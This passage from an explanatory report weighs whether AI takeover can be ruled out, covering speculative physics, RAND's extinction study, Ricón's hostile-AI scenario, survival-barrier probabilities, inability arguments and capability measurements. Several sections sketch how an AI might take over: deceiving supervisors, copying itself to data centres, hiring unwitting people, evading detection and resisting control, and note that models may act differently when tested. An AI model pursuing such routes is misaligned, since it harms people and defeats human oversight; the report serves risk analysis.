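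Kent also thinks new physics is unlikely to allow such extreme precision. He finds it less implausible that new physics would give a smaller but still significant advantage over quantum computers, and perhaps more powerful machine learning.

### Would gravity be nonlinear?

Gravity is the most concrete candidate for a nonlinear effect. Suppose a particle is in a superposition of two places. If gravity is quantum, the particle's gravitational field is in a superposition too. In "semiclassical" gravity, the particle has only one field, produced by its mass averaged over the two positions. The particle's wave then affects its own motion, which makes the theory nonlinear.

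*Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas, 2026) shows that this nonlinearity would be enough for the stretching method. Fox and colleagues take this as evidence that semiclassical gravity is false, because they think any theory of physics should respect the principle, held by many computer scientists, that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

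In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) reject the principle, arguing that physicists should work out how powerful computers can be from the laws of physics, not choose the laws to fit a belief about computers. That seems right, though the belief still deserves some weight, since nobody has found a physical process that violates it.

Fedida and Kent agree, however, that nobody knows how much computing semiclassical gravity would allow. That depends on how precisely a machine could measure extremely weak gravitational fields despite the gravity of everything around it, from passing lorries to the Moon.

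One version of semiclassical gravity, in which quantum states never collapse, has already failed a test. In 1981 Don Page and C. D. Geilker used the random clicks of a Geiger counter to decide whether to place a heavy mass to the left or right of a sensitive pendulum. This version predicts that the pendulum will respond to the average of the two positions, but the pendulum responded to the mass's actual position. Versions in which states collapse survive this test, and Fedida and Kent have proposed one.

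Gravity could also be classical without helping computers. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has a theory in which classical gravity adds randomness to quantum systems, and Fox and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to it. Physicists have designed experiments to test whether gravity can entangle two small masses. If it can, that would be strong evidence against a classical field. Kent expects these experiments to become feasible much sooner than earlier proposals, but they are beyond today's technology.

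### Kent's credences

Kent gives his own probabilities, or credences, for these possibilities:

| Source of new physics | It exists | Much more powerful computing in theory | Much more powerful computing in the medium term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum measurements | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Laws connected with consciousness | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

He expects most physicists to choose lower numbers. He defends his own by pointing out that thoughtful physicists disagree about the measurement problem and consciousness, and by arguing that scientists have usually been overconfident in the theories of their day.

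He concentrates on computing because he doesn't expect new physics to provide a new source of energy. Nuclear physics provided one, but particle physics has offered nothing similar since the 1930s, and the serious theories that go beyond today's particle physics don't suggest one either.

Kent wants humans to discover any new physics that matters for computing before AI does. He supposes people may have about 30 years left to steer physics research. If they make the discovery in that time, they can take it into account while they are still designing AI systems and building in safeguards. If AI systems make it later, while designing their own successors, people may have little influence over how those systems use it.

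A weakness of this argument is that an early discovery would also give AI developers much more powerful computers when nobody knows how to make the resulting systems safe. Whether an early discovery is better depends on whether safety research would keep up. Kent lists the benefit of human discovery among the questions that still need careful study.

### How much new physics adds to the risk

Kent doesn't estimate the chance of an AI takeover, but his figures make it possible to calculate how much new computing physics could change it. Call new physics "usable" if people or machines could turn it into technology within decades, and let q be the probability of that. Then:

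P(takeover) = (1 − q) × P(takeover | no usable new physics) + q × P(takeover | usable new physics)

Kent's two medium-term figures add up to 0.02. The true total is lower if the two possibilities overlap, so on his figures q is at most 0.02. Rearranging the formula gives the difference that new physics makes:

P(takeover) − P(takeover | no usable new physics) = q × [P(takeover | usable new physics) − P(takeover | no usable new physics)]

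The difference in the square brackets can't be more than 1, so new computing physics can raise the risk by at most q, or two percentage points.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 5% without usable new physics and 50% with it. The total is then

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%

Even if new physics made a takeover certain, the total probability would be only 6.9%. New physics could also make a takeover less likely, because people could use better computers to find flaws in their software before an AI system exploited them.

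Known physics doesn't rule out an AI takeover. If somebody proved that it did, Vallati would be right to worry about gaps in physics. Two percentage points is still 20,000 times one in a million, so on Kent's figures new physics could keep the total risk above one in a million unless the chance of a takeover given such physics was below 1 in 20,000.

### Can we trust the two per cent?

Kent's medium-term figures cover only computing. New physics might also lead to weapons or materials that nobody has imagined, and nobody can assign a reliable probability to those. His point about energy makes this less worrying, but it is an extrapolation from the last 90 years and can't rule out a surprise.

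An AI system might also make the discovery sooner than people would. Vallati mentioned that researchers already used AI to make discoveries in physics, and one recent attempt concerned nonlinear quantum theory itself. Stephen Hsu credited OpenAI's model GPT-5 with the main idea of his paper *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), which proposes a test of whether nonlinear theories are compatible with relativity. (The paper's own acknowledgement describes a smaller role for AI, mainly checking results, formatting and exploring related work.)

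*Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) found that the test actually checks whether a theory's equations are local. Weinberg's theory passes it, although Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier that it would allow signals faster than light. When Oppenheim asked three leading models to review Hsu's paper, none noticed the error until he pointed them towards it. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) also disputes Hsu's conclusion, for different reasons.

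That is only one case, and the models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what later systems can do. A better reason to doubt that AI would find usable physics very quickly is that somebody also has to build the experiments, and then the machines. Peter Shor published a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers in 1994, using physics that was already decades old. Engineers have since spent more than 30 years trying to build a quantum computer large enough to threaten common encryption with his method.

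If an AI system discovered the new physics after escaping human control, the discovery could not explain the takeover. If it did so while people were still in control, q would be higher than an estimate based on Kent's figures. But for that to happen soon, AI would have to be very good at physics, and such a system might be dangerous even without new physics.

A more serious problem is that Kent's credences are soft. He doesn't derive them from data, and half of the 0.02 total depends on a view of consciousness that many people reject. If all his credences were a thousand times too high, new computing physics would add at most 0.002 percentage points. If his medium-term figures were ten times too low, it could add up to 20 points, and gaps in physics might then matter as much as gaps in our knowledge of AI. The record of quantum computing makes a 20-point increase hard to believe but doesn't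 rule it out.

A complete theory of physics would tell us whether q is 0 or 1, but we still could not calculate the risk from physics alone. Both terms in the formula contain the probability that AI systems would take over under certain conditions, which depends on what the systems can do, what they aim at and how people control them. The disagreement between LeCun, Hinton and Bengio doesn't depend on quantum theory either. Vallati named two kinds of ignorance as reasons to play safe, but his argument depends on our ignorance of AI.

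## Ruling out a takeover by examining the routes to it

No known law of nature prevents an AI takeover, but one could still list the ways an AI system might take over and show that each fails. Known science is often enough to judge a particular plan. The method works only if the list is complete and the plans on it lead to the outcome we are worried about.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, took this approach to human extinction. In May 2025 its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable,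 numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

They examined three routes:

- Nuclear war. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction like this.
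- Engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI system would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. RAND could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.
- Deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but a deliberate effort might leave them nowhere to go. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, although they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

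RAND also identified four things an AI system would need on any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that causing extinction would be very hard for AI but not completely impossible, though he opposes shutting AI down over that possibility.

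The hypothesis covered every possible scenario, so a single counterexample would refute it, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. Two of the three routes RAND examined stayed open, and even if all three had been closed, RAND would have shown only that those three were closed.

An AI could also combine these routes. The Sociable reports that the RAND team accepted that a capable adversary might do this, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. A plan that fails alone may therefore succeed as part of a larger one. With n routes there are 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 ways to use one or more of them. That is 7 for three routes and 1,023 for ten, so anyone trying to rule out a takeover route by route soon has many combinations to check.

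### Control takes much less than extinction

Critics who specialise in existential risk replied that RAND had set the wrong bar. People who seize power seldom kill all their new subjects. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands surrendered. The country had about 9 million inhabitants, so the deaths came to

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

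of the population, or about one person in 7,800. The critics conclude that an AI system could gain control at a tiny fraction of the cost of extinction, and could then take as long as it liked over anything further.

This figure makes the conquest look easier than it was. German troops had already been fighting in the country for four days, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht. The Dutch gave in to an army that could carry out its threats. An AI system would also need a way to carry out its threats, and we can't tell from the death toll in Rotterdam how hard that would be to get. German control also ended after five years, because Allied armies arrived from outside.

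Still, the example supports the critics' main point and in some ways understates it, because if an AI system controlled the whole world, nobody would be left outside to come to the rescue. The occupation also shows that control makes killing possible on a much larger scale. Once the Germans were running the country, they murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, far more people than had died in the invasion.

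RAND's own list of requirements shows how different the two bars are:

| What extinction requires, according to RAND | Does a takeover require it? |
|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | No. Control is useful for many goals, and people might also hand it over gradually |
| Control over key physical systems | To some extent, but people could operate them on the AI system's behalf |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Usually, at least until resistance is hopeless |
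| The ability to keep running without people | No, as long as living people maintain the system |

Extinction looks so hard to cause because of the first and last requirements, but a takeover needs neither. An AI system that depended on human engineers would have a reason to keep them alive.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a disaster ends in extinction only if the harm starts, spreads around the world, escapes every attempt to stop it, and then defeats the survivors' attempts to recover. Gradual disempowerment could happen without those steps, but it isn't automatic. Delegation to an AI system is harmless as long as people can still replace it or reverse its decisions, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could no longer do either.

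RAND's narrower question was still worth asking. The study gives good reasons to doubt that AI could exterminate humanity quickly, or do so by accident on any of the three routes. This affects how bad a takeover would be, because survivors might live decently or even regain control. RAND also found that an AI system would depend heavily on human help to exterminate humanity, and the same is true of many takeovers.

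### A hostile AI system without new science

Many stories of AI takeover rely on machinery that doesn't exist, such as swarms of self-copying nanomachines, and it is easy to dismiss them for that reason. In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, the blogger José Luis Ricón removed all such elements to see whether any danger was left. He made the following assumptions:

- The AI system descends from today's language models and runs on similar chips.
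- It makes no scientific discovery that radically increases its power, and no nanotechnology goes beyond what living things already do.
- It can't improve itself much.
- It can't manipulate people any better than the most skilled human con artist.
- Its goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable, and efforts to make it safe have failed.

The system still thinks quickly, remembers everything it reads and plans better than people do. Ricón compares it to an imaginary version of Google in which employees share their thoughts directly, have perfect memories and think 100 times as fast as normal. It would avoid the meetings, misunderstandings and staff turnover that take up much of real companies' time. He argues that such an entity could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

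Ricón considered computer break-ins, biological weapons and manipulation. He thought hacking was entirely realistic because criminals already do it for large sums. Incidents involving AI agents have since made it even less speculative. He was much more sceptical about manipulation. Advertisers have had strong incentives to find irresistible methods of persuasion, and they haven't found any. But an AI system wouldn't need such methods if it could pass for a human online, because it could earn or steal money and hire people who didn't know what they were working for.

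Ricón also found obstacles to a takeover. A large model needs too much memory to hide on a home computer. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes. He inferred that an AI system could copy itself usefully only to large data centres, which a few companies control and could secure. Some of his reviewers disagreed, because engineers can compress models or spread the computation over several sites, and he conceded that he might be wrong.

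Ricón considers the physical world the most important obstacle to a takeover. He writes in Nintil that, without advanced nanotechnology, an AI system needs either human cooperation or a decent number of general-purpose robots to gain any meaningful advantage. He doubts that anyone could design good robots without a lot of trial and error and experts on site. RAND's study and Ricón's essay start from different questions but reach much the same conclusion, that an AI would depend on people.

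Ricón concludes that AI can be dangerous without any science fiction, and that every argument that dismisses the risk entirely is flawed. He does not claim that a takeover is likely. He assumed the hostile goal and the failure of every safeguard, so his essay shows at most that the chance of disaster is not negligible under those assumptions. He thought that building larger versions of the models of his day, such as GPT-3, was most likely safe.

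Even the conditional claim rests on judgement. Ricón sketched several scenarios in which each step seems possible, but he didn't estimate how often a whole sequence would succeed against people trying to stop it, and he called for others to test such scenarios in detailed war games. Success would depend on the AI system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. He pointed out that a data centre sent back to seventeenth-century London could do very little, because an AI system gets its opportunities from networks, rented computers and people who deal with strangers online.

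### Could a list of routes ever be complete?

RAND's critics also objected that nothing would confine an advanced AI system to the three routes RAND chose. A stronger version of this objection is that no list of routes drawn up by humans could be complete. A club player who faces AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, can be sure of losing without being able to predict AlphaGo's moves. Similarly, we may be confident that a very intelligent system will reach its goal but have no idea how. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. By this reasoning, an AI system will find a way to take over even if we block every route we can think of.

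Ricón rejects this reasoning in its strongest form. Its defenders sometimes give the example of air conditioning, which nobody in the tenth century would have thought of as a way to cool a room. Ricón replies that people then didn't know the physics it uses, whereas we know roughly all the physics that matters on Earth. He also thinks it very unlikely that society contains big, unnoticed regularities that a machine could exploit. He does expect surprises in software. In 2021 security researchers at Google explained how attackers had taken over phones by sending an image file that used an old compression format hardly anyone would have thought dangerous.

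He argues that people can foresee the main steps of a takeover even if they can't foresee the details. A hostile AI system would have to acquire resources and protect itself, and early on it would have to work over the internet and get people to do things for it. That seems plausible, and it suggests listing what a takeover would need instead of the methods it might use, because the list of needs could be nearly complete while some methods will always be missed. If every possible plan requires human help, reliably denying that help would also stop the plans nobody has thought of.

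It is hard to keep an AI system from getting what it needs. It doesn't need everybody's help, and nothing in physics implies that everyone who could help would refuse, especially since they may think they are doing an ordinary job.

### Four barriers between humanity and disaster

Instead of asking how AI could destroy humanity, one can ask what would prevent it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two main ways. That gives four barriers:

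1. Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
4. Oversight: some powerful systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect them and switch them off.

To rule out destruction, a sceptic needs to establish only one of these barriers. Vallati's physical ceiling would have been one such barrier, a kind of technical plateau. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne find a serious problem with each. AI is attracting a lot of investment and talent, which makes a plateau less likely, and even if progress stopped at human ability, millions of such systems might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to hold even though each country and company gains by breaking it. AI systems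 may compete with people for resources and resist human control whatever their final goals are. Even harmless systems might not end the danger, because if one flew off into space and left us alone, its developers would go back to work on something more useful to them. Oversight depends on people and switches that sometimes fail.

To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that the barriers fail:

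P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails)
× P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails)
× P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail)
× P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

Someone who gives the barriers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% of holding, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, gets

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

or 21.6%. The paper works through five such sets of opinions:

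| Chance that the barrier holds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 | 0.6561 |

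The results range from one in ten thousand to about two in three. The pessimist thinks each of the four barriers is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so their results differ by a factor of 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable given the problems with each barrier, and conclude that the risk is significant.

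The chances in the table are opinions, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable, but it does show what a sceptic would have to believe. Even the strong optimist's result is one in 10,000, which is 100 times one in a million. To reach one in a million with four equally good barriers, each would have to hold with a probability of about 97%, even after the earlier ones had failed (0.032<sup>4</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>), and nobody has evidence that strong for any of the four.

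The answer also depends on how we count the barriers. The moderate optimist gives each of four barriers an even chance and gets 6.25%. Splitting the same protections into six barriers, each with an even chance, would give 1.6%, and merging them into two would give 25%. An even chance per barrier therefore isn't a neutral starting point, and each probability needs its own argument.

### What the estimate covers

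These figures cover a different set of outcomes from a takeover as this report defines it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, a drastic and very long fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They leave out cases in which AI systems rule but let people live more or less as they like. One of their happier versions of alignment has AI systems take over world government and humanity flourish under them. This report would count that as a takeover if people didn't want it and couldn't undo it, and including such cases would raise the figures. The paper also counts destruction by terrorists who use powerful AI, which is not a takeover, and removing those cases would lower the figures.

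The period matters too. They are asking whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and small risks build up over that long. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 years is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

This is why they think oversight would have to be nearly perfect. But the risk need not stay constant. If it were 0.1% a year for the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never exceed about 2%, however long humanity lasted. They reply that safeguards and dangerous abilities would advance at uneven rates, so there would be many periods when the available safeguards were inadequate for a new ability. That worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast about the distant future of technology, and nobody should be very sure of it. A policy for the next few decades needs estimates for that period, over which a technical plateau,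 for instance, is more plausible than over several thousand years.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying probabilities often gives the wrong answer because people treat connected events as independent. The formula in *AI Survival Stories* avoids this mistake, since each probability is conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. But these conditional probabilities are hard to judge. People can easily estimate how likely oversight is to work in general, then mistakenly use that number for a world in which every other barrier has already failed.

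Suppose that each barrier has a 10% chance of failing overall. If they were independent, all four would fail with a probability of 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in ten thousand. Now suppose that they share a cause of failure. Perhaps powerful AI turns out to be cheap and quick to build. There would then be no technical plateau, a ban would be hard to enforce, and researchers would have little time to work on alignment or oversight. Say that this has a 10% chance of being true, that each barrier then fails with a probability of 82%, and that otherwise each fails with a probability of 2%. Each barrier still has a 10% chance of failing overall:

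0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10

But the chance that all four fail is now

0.1 × 0.82<sup>4</sup> + 0.9 × 0.02<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.045

That is 4.5%, about 450 times the figure for independent barriers. These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that the problems for alignment and oversight overlap, since a system in conflict with people will also be harder to supervise.

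Dependence between the barriers can also lower the risk. A frightening accident with a badly aligned but fairly weak AI system might persuade governments to ban stronger ones, so a failure of alignment could strengthen the cultural plateau. The paper notes that safety measures that prevent small accidents might also prevent the ban. Shared causes of failure still matter most for showing that the risk is tiny, because a very small product of failure probabilities is only believable if the barriers fail for different reasons.

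### What closing a route can achieve

Routes have connections of their own, because an AI system that finds one closed may try another. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking a step can reduce the risk from one route without settling the overall risk, since other routes may share the same weaknesses. To see how much closing routes can do, divide the total according to the route that succeeds:

P(takeover) = P(takeover by a listed route) + P(takeover by an unlisted route)

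Suppose, for illustration, that the total is 5%, of which listed routes account for 4% and unlisted ones for 1%. If people closed every listed route perfectly, and an AI system that would have used one of them simply gave up, the risk would fall to 1%. If a quarter of the takeovers that people had blocked succeeded some other way, the risk would be

1% + ¼ × 4% = 2%

A fall in the risk from 5% to 2% would be well worth a lot of effort, but 2% is still far above one in a million. Examining the listed routes more carefully can't reduce the risk from unlisted ones, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. The cosmic-ray argument about colliders largely avoided this problem.

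An argument can cover unlisted routes only if it concerns something that every route requires. The most promising candidate is ability, because a system that can't carry out long plans, deceive people or recover from setbacks could hardly seize power by any route. Even an argument from ability would not cover every case, because people might gradually hand control to systems that had never tried to take it.

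## Ruling out a takeover by measuring AI systems

Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the case that an AI system is too weak to cause a given harm. If the argument is sound, it holds regardless of the system's goals or how carelessly people guard it. People can check it by testing real AI systems.

### From failed tests to a claim of safety

*Safety Cases* (2024), which describes ways to justify the safety of advanced AI, gives a standard structure for inability arguments. Applied to a takeover, it goes like this:

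1. A "red team", whose members play the attacker, works out how an AI system could take over if nobody restricted it, and what abilities it would need.
2. The red team designs "proxy tasks" that are easier than the real thing. A system that can't do them should have no chance of carrying out the plans.
3. The developers try hard to make the system succeed, for example by training it on human demonstrations of the tasks.
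4. The system still fails.
5. The developers show that it will go on failing for as long as people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. They conclude that it can't take over.

Failing an easy test can show that an AI system isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In the same way, a swimmer who can't finish one length of a pool can't cross the English Channel, and we don't need to test her at sea to know it. But if she finishes the length, we still know very little about whether she could cross. An AI system that passes an easy test likewise may or may not be dangerous, so that test can't show it to be safe.

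Proxy tasks for a takeover might include running a project for several weeks without help, breaking into a well-protected computer, or deceiving a supervisor who is looking for deception. Failing just one of them is enough to rule out a takeover by that system, provided that a takeover requires the ability being tested. It is easy to be wrong about which abilities are required, because one can often substitute for another. A system that can't break into computers could pay a criminal who can, and one that can't operate machinery could hire people to do it, as Ricón pointed out.

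The argument also depends on how well the red team finds plans. If its members overlook a plan that requires less ability than the ones they test, the system could fail every test and still be dangerous. *Safety Cases* therefore requires a red team that can compete with the AI system, and with its users, at finding plans. People can reasonably claim to compete with a system of modest ability, but hardly with one much cleverer than they are.

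### Why a score is a lower bound

A test records what a system achieved with particular instructions and tools in a limited time. Leaving aside luck and cheating, the system must be at least that capable, and it may be more so. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the inability argument to cyberattacks, recommends more effort to bring out a model's best performance when the potential attackers are more skilled. At the most demanding level, developers should ideally stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. But somebody may invent a better method next year, and the same model might then pass a test it had failed.

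Chance can hide an ability too. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes six attempts at each task. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do.) If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will fail all six with a probability of

0.99<sup>6</sup> ≈ 94%

Even a model that succeeds 39% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing six times in a row. This matters more for tasks that an AI system can keep attempting after it fails. A system that guesses passwords might fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, but a failed attempt to seize a power grid would probably alert everybody.

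Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test.

All of this applies to a single model, and the next one may be much more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) forecasts that developers will begin with inability arguments and later lose them. If AI kept improving, systems would eventually acquire the dangerous abilities, and developers would have to argue that the systems would not use them to cause unacceptable harm. That argument is harder to make, and developers would have to make it when mistakes would do more damage.

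### Thresholds that developers could no longer exclude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy that sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it will add safeguards. Under the version in force in 2025, a model needed stricter safeguards if it reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was not dangerous enough to need them.

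Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards, which protect against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests. Anthropic reported that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter safeguards, and it applied them as a precaution. It did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it did rule out the need for an even higher level of protection.

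This threshold concerned people who might misuse a model, so the decision is weak evidence about whether Opus 4 could take over. But it shows that an inability argument can fail even when no one has demonstrated that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI went through both stages with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

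- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, called High. By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In separate trials led by experts,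 it also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a developer may gain from describing its product as powerful. But OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the results, which makes them harder to dismiss as advertising. The figures are for the model with special access, which OpenAI restricts. An argument that AI systems are unable to take over has to hold for systems without such restrictions, so it can no longer rely on the best systems being bad at hacking.

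A takeover would require much more than hacking, since criminals and intelligence agencies have broken into computers for decades without taking over the world. But a sceptic now has to identify another ability that a takeover requires and Astra lacks.

### Time horizons, and tests that became too easy

The ability to carry out long tasks is a good candidate, because it is hard to see how an AI system could take over in a few minutes. METR measures this ability with a time horizon. It first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models equipped with tools so that they can act over many steps, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

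chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". It describes how difficult a task the agent can do, and not how long the agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

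In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Ruling out a takeover requires an upper limit on what AI can do, and METR's tests can no longer provide one for the strongest models because they include too few tasks that those models fail. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude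 Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Growth is very fast even after allowing for the noise. The best models' horizons rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings, which makes one doubling every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and if it were 66 hours, 3.5 months. METR (2026) also estimated that errors in the human times might justify cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't exclude anything from no cut to 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of almost 5 hours.

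There are better reasons to doubt that we can learn much about a takeover from the chart. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard, and that the tasks cover only software. We can use the curve to see how much the first objection matters. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours. Then b is about 0.86, and the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 5 minutes. (METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.) Taking over the world without being caught would presumably require reliability. But an agent that can check its work and retry may complete a long project even though it often fails at the parts.

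The second objection is also right. METR (2026) notes that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. An AI system could hire people to do physical work more easily than it could hire them to give it good judgement about messy situations. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most real work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

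Data that OpenAI has published about its own research work supports the sceptics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam found from this data that, between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the well-known forecast *AI 2027* would predict. This makes present systems look less dangerous than METR's chart does, but task length still grew, and real work inside a company doesn't test what a system could do if somebody tried to get its best performance.

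### AI that speeds up AI research

An argument about today's models holds only until much better ones arrive, so how quickly they improve matters. Good's intelligence explosion would begin with AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic also has a threshold for this, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

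In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and so below the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

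METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main figure, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

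Five days later, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that report.

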